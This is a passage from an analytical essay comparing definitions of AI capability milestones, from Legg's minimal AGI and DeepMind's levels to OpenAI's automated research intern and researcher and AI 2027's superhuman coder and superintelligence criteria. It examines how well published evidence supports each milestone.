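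Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. The system first attempts a large collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which testers know typical human performance. Failing any of them disqualifies it. If it passes, a team that can examine its inner workings spends a few months looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. If the team finds no such task, Legg would call the system an AGI for most practical purposes.

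Morris and colleagues matched an earlier version of Legg's definition to Competent AGI, but minimal AGI is stricter about breadth and less strict about skill, so the definitions don't rank either above the other. Minimal AGI must do everything typical people can do, whereas a Competent AGI can have some weaknesses but must match the median *skilled* adult on other tasks.

The system with scores at the 95th and 30th percentiles is again hard to classify, because the result depends on its weak areas. If they include contract law, it would pass, because someone at the 30th percentile of people with legal skills is far better at contract law than a typical person. If they include following a conversation, the system would be somewhat worse than a typical person, because nearly everyone has that skill. Whether it then fails depends on how much worse the testers allow it to be.

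Legg put the chance of minimal AGI, a system that can do whatever people typically do, at 50% by 2028. He expected full AGI, which would match the most exceptional human thinking, three to six years later.

### Floors, averages and cognitive profiles

Two papers from 2026 deal with uneven abilities more directly. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) treats a system's level as the floor of its general capability, with stronger skills rising above it. (This is Dan Altman of Google DeepMind, not OpenAI's Sam Altman.) A few isolated weaknesses might not lower the floor, but weakness on 40% of tasks surely would, so the system in the example would be an Emerging AGI. The paper is its authors' opinion, not official company policy.

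It also proposes a *jaggedness index*. For each task, a tester subtracts the human average from the AI system's score and divides by the standard deviation of the human scores. The result, *z*, is the number of standard deviations by which the system is above or below average. The tester caps *z* at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extraordinary skill can't dominate. The index is the standard deviation of the *z* values across all *N* tasks:

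J = √[(1/N) Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²]

If human scores follow a normal distribution, the system in the example has a *z* of 1.64 on its strong tasks and −0.52 on its weak ones. Its average *z* is 0.78, or about the 78th percentile, and its index is 1.06. The same scores would rank the system as Emerging by the floor, Competent by the average and Expert by a simple majority of tasks.

The index can show whether AI's abilities are becoming more even. In an illustration with only two tests, one of math and one of visual reasoning, it fell from 1.50 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both scores rose, but visual reasoning, the weaker one, rose more.

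*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from March 2026, replaces the open-ended list of tasks with ten cognitive faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and a large sample of people. Each system would get a profile of ten scores, showing the percentage of people it outperformed on each faculty.

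The paper describes three kinds of profile. A system below the human median on at least one faculty is likely to struggle with some real work. One above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Great reasoning can't make up for poor memory in such a profile. But a faculty's score may combine many tasks, so the average could still hide a serious weakness. The paper doesn't specify which profile would make a system an AGI.

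### Which adults, which tasks and at what cost

The percentiles depend heavily on who counts as skilled. Suppose 100,000 people can do some machine learning research, and the best 2,000 of them work at leading AI companies. An AI system level with the 1,000th-best person would be Exceptional compared with the whole group, because it would be at about the 99th percentile, but only Competent compared with the company researchers, where it would be at about the 50th. To be Exceptional among the company researchers, it would have to match roughly the 20th-best.

 

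The baseline has also changed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* compares AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of a high school education. This is closer to the "well-educated adult" of *A Definition of AGI* than to the skilled adults of the original levels, and it makes a high percentile much easier to reach on specialist tasks. Most high school graduates can't prove a theorem in advanced mathematics, so a system could outperform 99% of them and still be weak at it.

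Tools raise a similar problem. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison may use them, including tools that use AI. If AI tools are allowed, the human standard will rise as AI improves, and a system could drop to a lower level without getting worse.

There is still no agreed list of tasks. Morris and colleagues proposed no test, partly because they wanted people from many fields and organizations to help choose the tasks. They also think any good test will need new tasks over time. The ten faculties narrow the choice, but good tests for several of them, including learning and social cognition, were largely missing in March 2026.

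The levels also set no limit on speed or cost, so a system could be an Expert AGI even if it cost far more than the experts it matched. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends measuring response speed separately, since a system that fixes a bug in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, but it sets no minimum speed. The lack of limits matters little for classifying abilities, but it makes the levels much less useful for predicting how AI will affect a company or an economy.

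### The levels on the research scale

None of the levels guarantees a position on the common scale. "Most cognitive tasks" could leave out AI research, and even a highly capable system might be too slow or expensive to replace anyone. The positions below are therefore expectations that assume the tasks include AI research and a company can afford to run many copies of the system.

Competent AGI probably belongs at adequacy. It would match the median person who has each research skill, which should be enough to make some progress alone. The main doubt is whether it could combine those skills over months of work, because the levels don't specify how long the tasks are. Parity is less likely, because a leading AI company's staff are much better than the median and would still supply most of the good ideas.

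Exceptional AGI, the former Virtuoso level, probably belongs at parity. Even if half of a leading company's researchers were better than the AI at a given part of the job, the AI could work on far more projects at once than they could. Shah and colleagues note that just running human-level abilities at much greater scale and speed could produce results beyond what people achieve. But the very best researchers might still have better research taste than the AI, so dismissing them could slow the company down.

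Superhuman general AI probably belongs at supremacy. If it chose and ran experiments better than any researcher, human involvement would mostly cause delays, as it does in chess. It could still fall short of supremacy if research taste were among the minority of tasks at which it was not superhuman, or if computing power were so scarce that the company still needed human labor.

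## OpenAI's automated research intern and automated AI researcher

Unlike the levels of AGI, OpenAI's two goals are specifically about AI research, which should make them easier to place on the research scale. But OpenAI has published only a sentence or two about what each goal requires.

### The goals of October 2025

Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the goals in a livestream on October 28, 2025. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In a post the next day, which *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces, Altman added that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and warned, "We may totally fail at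 this goal."

The description of the intern became more specific in March 2026, when Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described an "autonomous AI research intern" able to handle tasks that would take a person a few days. In July, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest model, over a human research intern for most tasks.

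On September 6, OpenAI said it had met the first goal and defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The task length matches the March description, so OpenAI did not choose it at the last minute. But the intern, earlier described as "autonomous", now worked under human direction, and the definition did not mention how many GPUs it had to run on.

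### What the definition requires

Under this definition, a person decides what the system works on. Repeating a published experiment with a smaller model to see whether the result still holds is a well-defined task, because the method and the goal are clear from the start. Finding out why a model performs poorly on long documents is much less well defined, because most of the work is deciding what to test. A system that could do only the first task could still count as an intern.

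OpenAI's definition uses the phrase "can carry out" without specifying how often the system must succeed. An agent that completed one in ten of its three-day tasks would arguably meet this definition. METR's time horizons, by contrast, come with a stated success rate, usually 50%.

The definition also does not limit how much time a researcher can spend steering the agent. If a task would take a researcher three days alone, an agent that needed one day of correction would save the researcher two days. If the corrections took four days, the researcher would have finished sooner alone, but the agent would still have carried out the task under human direction.

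"A few days" refers to how long a skilled researcher would need for the task, not how long the agent runs. An agent might do three days of human work in an hour or take a week over it, so the phrase indicates the size of the task but not the agent's speed or cost.

### How a human intern compares

Human interns also get their projects from someone else and need help along the way. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) accepts the comparison for this reason but notes that it limits how much the milestone proves.

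In one respect the definition requires more than an intern's ability, because it measures tasks by the time a *skilled* researcher would need. A newcomer to the field might need two weeks for a job that takes an experienced colleague three days.

In other respects, OpenAI's definition is less demanding than a human internship, since it requires neither months of sustained work nor any learning on the job. Internships often last months, and an intern who spends that time on one project has to remember what went wrong in the first week and change the plan when early results disappoint. A good intern also needs less help by the end. But a company can run thousands of copies of an AI system at once, so even a mediocre automated intern could do an enormous amount of work.

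### The published evidence

OpenAI published figures on its agents with the announcement, and a second report on November 18. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarize the second report. In the September figures, "researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

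| Measure | Earlier figure | October 2026 | Bearing on the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 per human workday (mid-August) | 5.7 per researcher per day | Usage only |
| Daily agent use, median researcher | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 | Usage only |
| Daily agent use, 90th-percentile researcher | Over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 | Usage only |
| Success without intervention, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% | Relevant, but the tasks are short |
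| Success without intervention, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% | Relevant, but the tasks are short |

The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays, which attracted the most attention, measures how long OpenAI's agents ran, not how much they produced. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) instead took it to mean that agents produced more than three days of research output for every day of human work. eWeek calculated that 3.1 workdays come to 24.8 hours of runtime for each eight-hour human day. A researcher could reach that total by running four agents for a little over six hours each. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the total would be the same if the agents spent much of that time retrying failures.

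The dollar figures are also hard to interpret. They are based on the prices OpenAI charges outside customers for the same work, so they rise whenever researchers switch to a more expensive model. The programmer Simon Willison noticed on OpenAI's chart that the median stayed around $150 a day from June into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. His best guess was that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, the rise shows that researchers found the new model worth using, but it doesn't show how large a task the model could complete.

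Experiments are closer to research itself. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown significantly. Some teams had held office hours to help colleagues with faulty experiments, and one team stopped holding them because agents were handling so many of the problems. This suggests the agents are useful, but most troubleshooting doesn't take a skilled researcher several days.

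The success rates are the most relevant evidence. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have biased the rates in either direction. Success rates generally rose between January and July. The November report used an updated method and counted successes without human intervention. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so better agents may not account for all of the improvement.

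These success rates cover tasks of up to eight hours, whereas the definition includes tasks of a few days. In October, the rate was 46% at one task length and 35% at twice that length. If it kept falling by the same proportion with each doubling, agents working without help would complete about 20% of tasks that last two to four working days. This is a rough extrapolation, and the rate with help would be higher. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a required success rate, so it's unclear whether that would be high enough.

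In the months before the announcement, over half of agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. That would count against a claim of full autonomy, but an intern is allowed supervision. The figure also combines very different kinds of help. The Rundown AI gives an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Approving a finished repair takes much less human work than finding the fault for the agent.

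Success also varied greatly with the type of work. EconoTimes reports that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. Whether an agent is a reliable intern could therefore depend on the team's work.

The minimal share of high-level planning in the agents' output doesn't count against the intern claim either, because people are supposed to do the planning. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. This is a crude way to measure planning, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence and the code for an experiment thousands of lines. Long Yue, writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026), read from the charts that daily output of research and infrastructure code had grown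 by about 198,000 tokens per researcher since January, while output on choosing what to work on stayed low. OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities is better evidence of who was in charge than the token counts.

### OpenAI's assessment of itself

Gear Live objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. It thought the figures were probably accurate, but nobody outside the company could check them.

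OpenAI acknowledged many of the weaknesses. It called its measurements preliminary, wrote that some were easy to collect but hard to interpret, and did not expect research progress to increase as fast as the measurements did. It also presented the result as a finding "according to our measurements", without naming a test that the agents had passed.

OpenAI's claim is probably true, mainly because the definition is so easy to meet. Agents that finish about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help can probably finish some longer ones with help. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They also found rapid improvement in abilities relevant to AI research, but said these abilities were getting harder to measure. Their finding fits the trend OpenAI reported but does not test its claim about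 tasks of a few days. Because the definition sets no success rate or limit on steering, OpenAI could reasonably have announced an intern some months earlier or waited until its agents were much more reliable.

Gear Live suggested watching whether better models start arriving faster. That would help show whether AI is speeding up research, but not whether OpenAI has an automated intern, since more chips could also speed up progress. In a more direct test, an outside group would choose a sample of multi-day tasks in advance, limit how much time researchers could spend helping, and count how many results those researchers accepted.

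### The automated AI researcher

OpenAI's September post describes the second goal as a system that would advance both deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) while working "under human supervision". Pachocki was more specific in the 2025 livestream, describing a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*.

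The automated researcher differs from the intern mainly in taking on larger projects with more independence. An intern might run a planned set of experiments on a training method. The researcher would get a broader aim, such as halving the cost of training, and would have to come up with methods, drop the ones that failed and deliver one that worked. This requires research taste, which the intern can largely get from the person directing it.

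It is less clear whether the system must choose its own aims. Kahn wrote that the system could set its own research questions, which goes beyond what OpenAI and Pachocki said. Suppose a manager asks a system to halve the cost of training, and it delivers a method two months later without further help. That system would fit Pachocki's description but not Kahn's. Pachocki's wording is the better guide because he was describing his own company's goal.

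OpenAI hasn't said which decisions the supervisors would keep. People now set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. An automated researcher would have to take over many of the judgments about results, at least within a project. OpenAI seems to want people to keep making safety and deployment decisions. It says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control.

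In interviews for the November report, OpenAI staff criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". According to The Rundown AI, they said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. These are a few people's impressions, but they concern the ability that most distinguishes the two goals.

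OpenAI's definition does not specify how good the researcher has to be. Altman's word "legitimate" suggests a competent professional, whereas *AI 2027*'s superhuman AI researcher has to outperform the best people in the field. The definition also omits any success rate, cost or number of copies, so OpenAI will again have considerable freedom to decide whether it has met the goal.

### Both goals on the research scale

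The definition of the intern guarantees only the lowest position on the scale, below adequacy. If OpenAI's staff left, a system that could only carry out tasks under human direction would finish its current work and stop. A particular system might do better, for example if some agents could write useful assignments for others, but the definition does not require this.

A survey in the November report suggests that agents can meet the intern definition while falling well short of parity, the point at which losing the AI would slow research more than losing all the staff. The median respondent, out of 101, said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. These answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, and respondents may have assumed that the least useful colleagues would go first, but 40% is far below the 100% they should be willing to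 give up at parity.

The automated AI researcher probably belongs at adequacy or higher. A system that could deliver large projects on its own should be able to make some progress without staff, even if it kept pursuing the last goals they gave it. It could reach parity if OpenAI could run enough copies, since thousands of competent researchers working around the clock might contribute more than a much smaller human staff. But it might fall short of parity if people still supplied most of the important ideas, because losing them could then slow progress more than losing the AI.

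An automated researcher working "under human supervision" could still have reached supremacy, the point at which removing the humans would speed research up. The company may keep supervisors because the system needs their ideas, or because it wants to check that the system is behaving safely. If safety were the only reason, removing them would make research faster and more dangerous. According to Kahn, Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident companies are in their monitoring. By 2028, then, an automated researcher might have supervisors who mainly slow it down to keep it safe.

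## AI 2027's superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher

*AI 2027* has numbers for how good, fast and cheap an AI must be to reach its milestones, while OpenAI has not published these requirements for its automated researcher. The numbers come from two forecasts that accompanied the story in April 2025. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines four milestones, and *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines the first slightly differently. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project revised the definitions but kept most of the names, so a forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher" can now refer to either of two capability levels.

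### The definitions of April 2025

| Milestone | Tasks | Required skill | Speed and number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Coding tasks in AI research, including implementing experiments but not thinking of them or choosing between them | Does the job of the company's top coder | 30 times as fast as the top coder, with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers, on 5% of its compute |
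| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research | Does the job of the best AI researcher | 30 times as fast as the best researcher, with the same number of agents |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | All of AI research | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the gap between its median and best researchers | Same as for the superhuman AI researcher |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task | Exceeds the best professional in each field by twice the gap between the median and the best | "Roughly" the same, for every task |

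None of the four milestones requires physical work. AI 2027 compares the coder and both kinds of researcher with people at the leading AI company, and superintelligence with whole professions. The coder and the superhuman researcher must also be able to replace other top staff with different specialties, so a system that could replace only one star programmer would not qualify.

Speed here means how quickly an agent finishes a task, not how fast it writes, and excludes time spent waiting for experiments to run. One agent may consist of several copies of a model, for example if they all attempt a task and the best attempt is used. The 5% figure is roughly the share of compute that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected companies to be using for automated research by then.

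### A superhuman coder at a company of 1,000 researchers

A company with 1,000 researchers would have to be able to run 30,000 coding agents at once on 5% of its compute, leaving the rest for training, experiments and customers. Each agent would finish in one day a job that takes the company's top coder 30 working days. Together, the agents would do as much coding as 900,000 people who were all as good as the top coder.

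Exceeding one requirement does not make up for failing another. A system that ran 60,000 agents at 15 times the top coder's speed would supply the same total labor but would be too slow. One that met the requirements for agent count and speed but needed 20% of the company's compute would use too much compute. The speed requirement is an average, though, so a system could be fairly slow at a few kinds of coding and still qualify.

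A company also can't reach the milestone by dismissing people. If it dismissed 900 of its 1,000 researchers, 30 times the remaining staff would be only 3,000 agents. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore count the researchers the company would have had if automation had not affected hiring.

Lifland and Jurkovic count research *engineers* instead of researchers. If 400 of the 1,000 staff were engineers, their definition would require only 12,000 agents, so a system that could run 20,000 would meet it but not the definition that counts researchers.

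### What the progress multiplier measures

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the superhuman coder to give the company an *AI R&D progress multiplier* of 5, meaning that the company makes as much progress on algorithms and data in one week as it would make in five weeks without AI help. The comparison assumes that the company doesn't add much compute in either case. Without AI help, people must choose, design and carry out the research, but they can still run experiments on AI systems and use them to produce training data.

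The multiplier compares two speeds at the same moment, so it doesn't show how fast progress is in absolute terms. *AI 2027* gives the example of a training cost that halves every year under human research. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before researchers ran out of improvements. If algorithms were already close to their limits, an AI system could therefore have an enormous multiplier while software barely improved.

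Lifland later acknowledged on AXRP that the original forecast of the coder's arrival had overlooked that each further improvement is harder to find. It had assumed that a multiplier of 2 would keep progress at twice the old speed. The group now calls the multiplier "uplift".

A high multiplier also doesn't show what the AI could do alone, so it isn't enough to place a system on the research scale.

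### Why much faster coding gives a multiplier of only 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster, because the agents are fast, numerous and all as good as the top coder. Research as a whole would speed up less, because researchers also have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

Suppose a project takes four days of coding, four of running experiments and two of analysis. Making the coding 100 times faster would cut the total from ten days to about six, a speedup of only 1.7 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a larger speedup because they expect the company to reorganize its research around faster coding.

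| Change | Estimated effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and unattended runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots shared by agents that are copies of each other | 0.8 to 1 times |

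The first change has the largest effect. Today, if a company gave its best team all its compute instead of 20%, the team might progress only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With almost instant coding, the next experiment could start as soon as the last one finished, and the team might progress nearly five times as fast.

Multiplying typical values from the five ranges gives about 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5, which they call "just a guess". They had a reason to go higher, because the calculation ignores some help that the coder would probably give with choosing experiments. They also had reasons to go lower. The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they found too high to believe and replaced with 25, and this casts some doubt on the method. Multiplying the factors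 also assumes that they are separate, but the savings from running smaller experiments and from wasting less compute partly overlap.

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* argues that even 5 is too high, because engineers do much besides writing code, and because progress depends on compute and data as well as talent. On this view, making the talent five times as productive would speed up research by much less than five times. The point about engineers' other work is weaker against this definition than it may appear, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the coder to run and monitor experiments as well as program them. The point about compute and data is harder to answer. Kokotajlo and Lifland generally reply to arguments about bottlenecks that choosing better experiments makes the whole process more valuable, however slow the other steps are. That reply works for an automated researcher,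 but the superhuman coder isn't required to choose experiments. Its figure of 5 therefore depends on how much compute better engineering can save, and the evidence for that is mostly the forecasters' own judgment.

### What separates the coder from the researcher

The superhuman coder can't arrive after the superhuman AI researcher, because a system that does all of AI research at the required speed and scale also does the coding. This assumes that the company's top coder counts as one of its top researchers. If the best researcher were a mediocre programmer, a system that matched only that person would not be a superhuman coder. The superhuman AI researcher must also match other top researchers with complementary skills, probably to cover this case.

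The coder may lack research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. On AXRP, Lifland explained that a researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much value from the same experiment compute. Adding coding labor runs into limits sooner, and in the newer AI Futures Model even an unlimited amount would speed up research only about 15 times, because the company would still have the same chips and the same research taste.

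To estimate how much research taste varies, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which research taste alone accounted for 3.25. The sample is very small, but the answers suggest that an excellent coder with ordinary taste could still be far from an excellent researcher.

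The forecasters disagree on how much research taste the first superhuman coder will have. Lifland and Jurkovic expect it to match at least the median researcher at a leading company, while *Takeoff Forecast* assumes the 25th percentile. The definition of a superhuman coder requires neither level. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will also be a superhuman AI researcher. One reason is that people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard for AI. Another is that a great engineer and a great scientist might plan and recover from mistakes in much the same way, and differ mainly in what they know.

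AI 2027 predicts that the coder will more often need further training. Developers might have it manage a team of other agents or predict the results of experiments before they are run. They might also train a model only on information that is at least six months old, then ask it which research directions have since succeeded. This training is difficult because checking whether a piece of research has contributed anything is much harder than checking code by running tests. If that difference is large enough, companies will need new training methods and not just new exercises.

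METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats research taste and software engineering as one skill. Its forecast can be used for the arrival of either an automated coder or an automated researcher, but not for the time between them. Some work does require both skills, such as when an engineer notices a strange result and decides whether it is a bug or a discovery.

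### The weaker definitions of December 2025

In its December update, the AI Futures Project made the *Automated Coder* its main coding milestone. It kept the name "superhuman AI researcher" but dropped the requirements for 30 times the speed and 30 times the number.

| Milestone | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | 30 times as many agents as researchers, each 30 times as fast as the top coder | Automated Coder: alone, as productive as the company's human coders without AI |
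| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher's skill, with both 30-times requirements | An Automated Coder with the research taste of a staff made up entirely of top researchers |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Twice the gap, with both 30-times requirements | Twice the gap, plus the coding ability of an Automated Coder |
| Artificial superintelligence | Twice the gap at every cognitive task | Twice the gap in 95% of US remote jobs |

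Compute is still limited. The Automated Coder can use 5% of the company's compute, and the superhuman researcher can use 1% for research taste, because people currently spend more time on coding than on choosing experiments. Both definitions are set in a hypothetical company as it was in December 2025, so the standard stays fixed as companies change.

The superhuman coder is harder to build than the Automated Coder. It has to match a human staff in which every person has been copied 30 times and sped up 30 times, while the Automated Coder only has to match the staff as they are. The superhuman coder's definition is easy to misread. On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, first took it to mean a system that needed 30 times as many agents, each working 30 times as fast, to equal the human staff, which would make it weaker than a system that could match them without that advantage.

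AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a short version of the Automated Coder's definition, which is met when the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is parity applied only to coding.

At that point, the company could still have good reason to keep its programmers. Suppose coding consists of ten parts, each of which takes the staff one day. The AI does nine of them almost instantly but needs ten days for the last. Either alone would take ten days, so the AI just qualifies as an Automated Coder. If the staff did the last part and the AI did the rest, they would finish in one day. Dismissing the programmers would therefore cut the company's coding output by 90%.

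The forecasters' numbers imply something similar. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI will speed up coding about 20 times when it reaches this milestone, or 32 times in the full model. If the staff with AI produce 20 times as much as the staff alone, and the AI alone only equals the staff alone, losing the staff would reduce output by 95%. Cotra's test for nearly full automation of AI research in Planned Obsolescence allows a loss of less than 25%. The December update says the Automated Coder can "fully automate" a project's coding, but the precise definition allows a much weaker system.

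The change to the definition of the superhuman AI researcher is more likely to cause confusion, because the name stayed the same. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and an AI system can do the work of 1,000 researchers who are all as good as the company's best, at ordinary human speed. That system is a superhuman AI researcher under the December definition. To meet the April definition, it would have to do the work of 30 times as many researchers, each working 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labor. Both definitions only require the AI to match the best researcher's skill, but the April one also required it to be faster and more numerous. Under the December definition, the AI is superhuman mainly in the sense that no real company has a staff made up entirely of its best people.

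The two versions could arrive close together despite the 900-fold difference in labor. The August 2026 update calls the superhuman coder "similar but somewhat stronger" than the Automated Coder. Still, a forecast for one version isn't evidence that the forecasters expected the other at the same time.

### Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI and superintelligence

The April milestones went straight from superintelligent AI research to superintelligence at everything. The December update added a milestone for broad ability, *Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Charts in the group's later updates use this definition for AGI.

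In the more precise version, the system has the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must then be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US. It doesn't have to do them all at once, since there might not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI compute.

If there were 40 million remote jobs, the system would have to be capable of 38 million of them and efficient enough to do any 3.8 million of those at the same time. It could not qualify by doing only the jobs that need the least compute. This version is therefore stricter about cost than RAND's definition of top-expert-dominating AI, which allows whatever resources are adequate. It is less strict than Cotra's, because half of a country's AI compute could cost far more than the salaries of the people replaced.

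The short and precise versions could give different results for an AI system that did every accountant's job as well as a typical accountant but worse than the best. It could presumably automate the jobs, since most companies employ typical accountants. But the name and the short version both point to the stricter standard of being as good as the top experts, so the system should probably not count.

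The December version of superintelligence covers the same 95% of remote jobs but requires far more skill. In each job, the system must exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. This version also redefines the "median professional" as the median of everyone who took the SAT, the US college admissions test, if all of them had trained for the job, instead of people actually working in the field. The forecasters chose this definition so that the standard would not depend on how many people enter a profession and how good they are.

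This change could make superintelligence harder to reach in some fields. Theoretical physicists are a highly selected group, so the median SAT-taker with the same training would probably be worse than the median physicist. That widens the gap to the best physicist, and the AI has to exceed the best physicist by twice that gap. But the required range of tasks narrowed from every cognitive task to 95% of remote jobs. That was sensible, because "every cognitive task", read literally, would make superintelligence impossible. The best human tic-tac-toe player, for example, already plays perfectly, so no AI could be much better.

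### What "twice the gap" means

The April definition explains what twice the gap means in two ways, which usually give different answers. Let *R* be the value of the top researcher's work divided by the value of the median researcher's. If the top researcher's work is worth ten times as much, *R* is 10.

Kokotajlo and Lifland first require the AI's lead over the top researcher to be "2 doublings more" than that researcher's lead over the median, *R*. Two extra doublings multiply *R* by four, so if *R* is 10, the AI would be worth 4*R*, or 40, top researchers. They then explain that the difference is "2x greater in log space", which means twice as many doublings. A tenfold lead is about 3.3 doublings, and twice as many would make the AI worth *R*², or 100, top researchers.

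| Top researcher compared with median (*R*) | "2 doublings more" (4*R*) | "2x greater in log space" (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 13 times the top | About 10.6 times the top |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6.25 | 25 | About 39 |
| 10 | 40 | 100 |

The two readings agree only when *R* is 4. The forecasters happened to guess 4 before they saw the survey answers, and their August 2026 estimate for research taste is also about 4, so the ambiguity makes little difference to their forecasts. They probably intended the log-space reading, because they square 3.25 to get about 10 when calculating how much a superintelligent researcher would speed up progress.

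The AI Futures Project removed the ambiguity in December by using standard deviations, a measure of how far someone is from the middle of a group. It finds the percentage of researchers that an AI system would outperform and converts this to standard deviations above the median, assuming a normal distribution (a bell curve). If *s* is that number, the system is a superintelligent AI researcher when:

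s(AI) − s(top) = 2 × [s(top) − s(median)]

In a company of 1,000, the best researcher is about one in a thousand, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The AI must be another 6.2 above that, or about 9.3 above the median. If each standard deviation multiplies the value of someone's work by the same amount, as the April forecast assumed, this gap gives the same answer as *R*². If *R* is 4, the AI would be worth 16 top researchers, or 64 median ones.

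On a bell curve, only about one person in 10²⁰ is 9.3 standard deviations above the median, and roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so no actual group of people could be expected to include one. The forecasters therefore imagine an unlimited supply of researchers from parallel Earths. Even among a billion researchers from a million copies of the company, the best would typically be only about 6.0 standard deviations above the median. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland had speculated that a thousand or a million Earths might contain someone with ten times the research taste of today's best, a level they loosely equated with the superintelligent researcher. The two accounts assume different shapes for the distribution, and nobody can check which is right so far beyond the human range.

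The standard also depends on the size of the company, so the same AI system could meet it at a small company but not at a large one. The best of 100 researchers would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, which would put the superintelligent researcher at 7.0. The best of 10,000 would be at about 3.7, which would put the superintelligent researcher at 11.2.

The figure of 9.3 therefore means little as a measurement, although it can serve as a setting in a model. A ratio such as 16 is more useful because researchers could, in principle, test it. They could give an AI system and the best human the same engineering help, then compare how much compute each needed to find an equally large improvement. The result would be rough and would depend on the chosen problems.

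People disagree about whether any system could pass such a test. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is a lot of room to improve on the best humans, since the differences between researchers seem to stay large even near the top. Second Thoughts notes that not everyone believes AI can be much better than a genius in every field. Chess programs are much better than the best players, but forecasting and persuasion may leave less room for improvement. AI research could be like chess or like those two fields. If luck largely determines which experiments work, even perfect judgment might not make a researcher 16 times as productive as the best human researcher.

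### The milestones on the research scale

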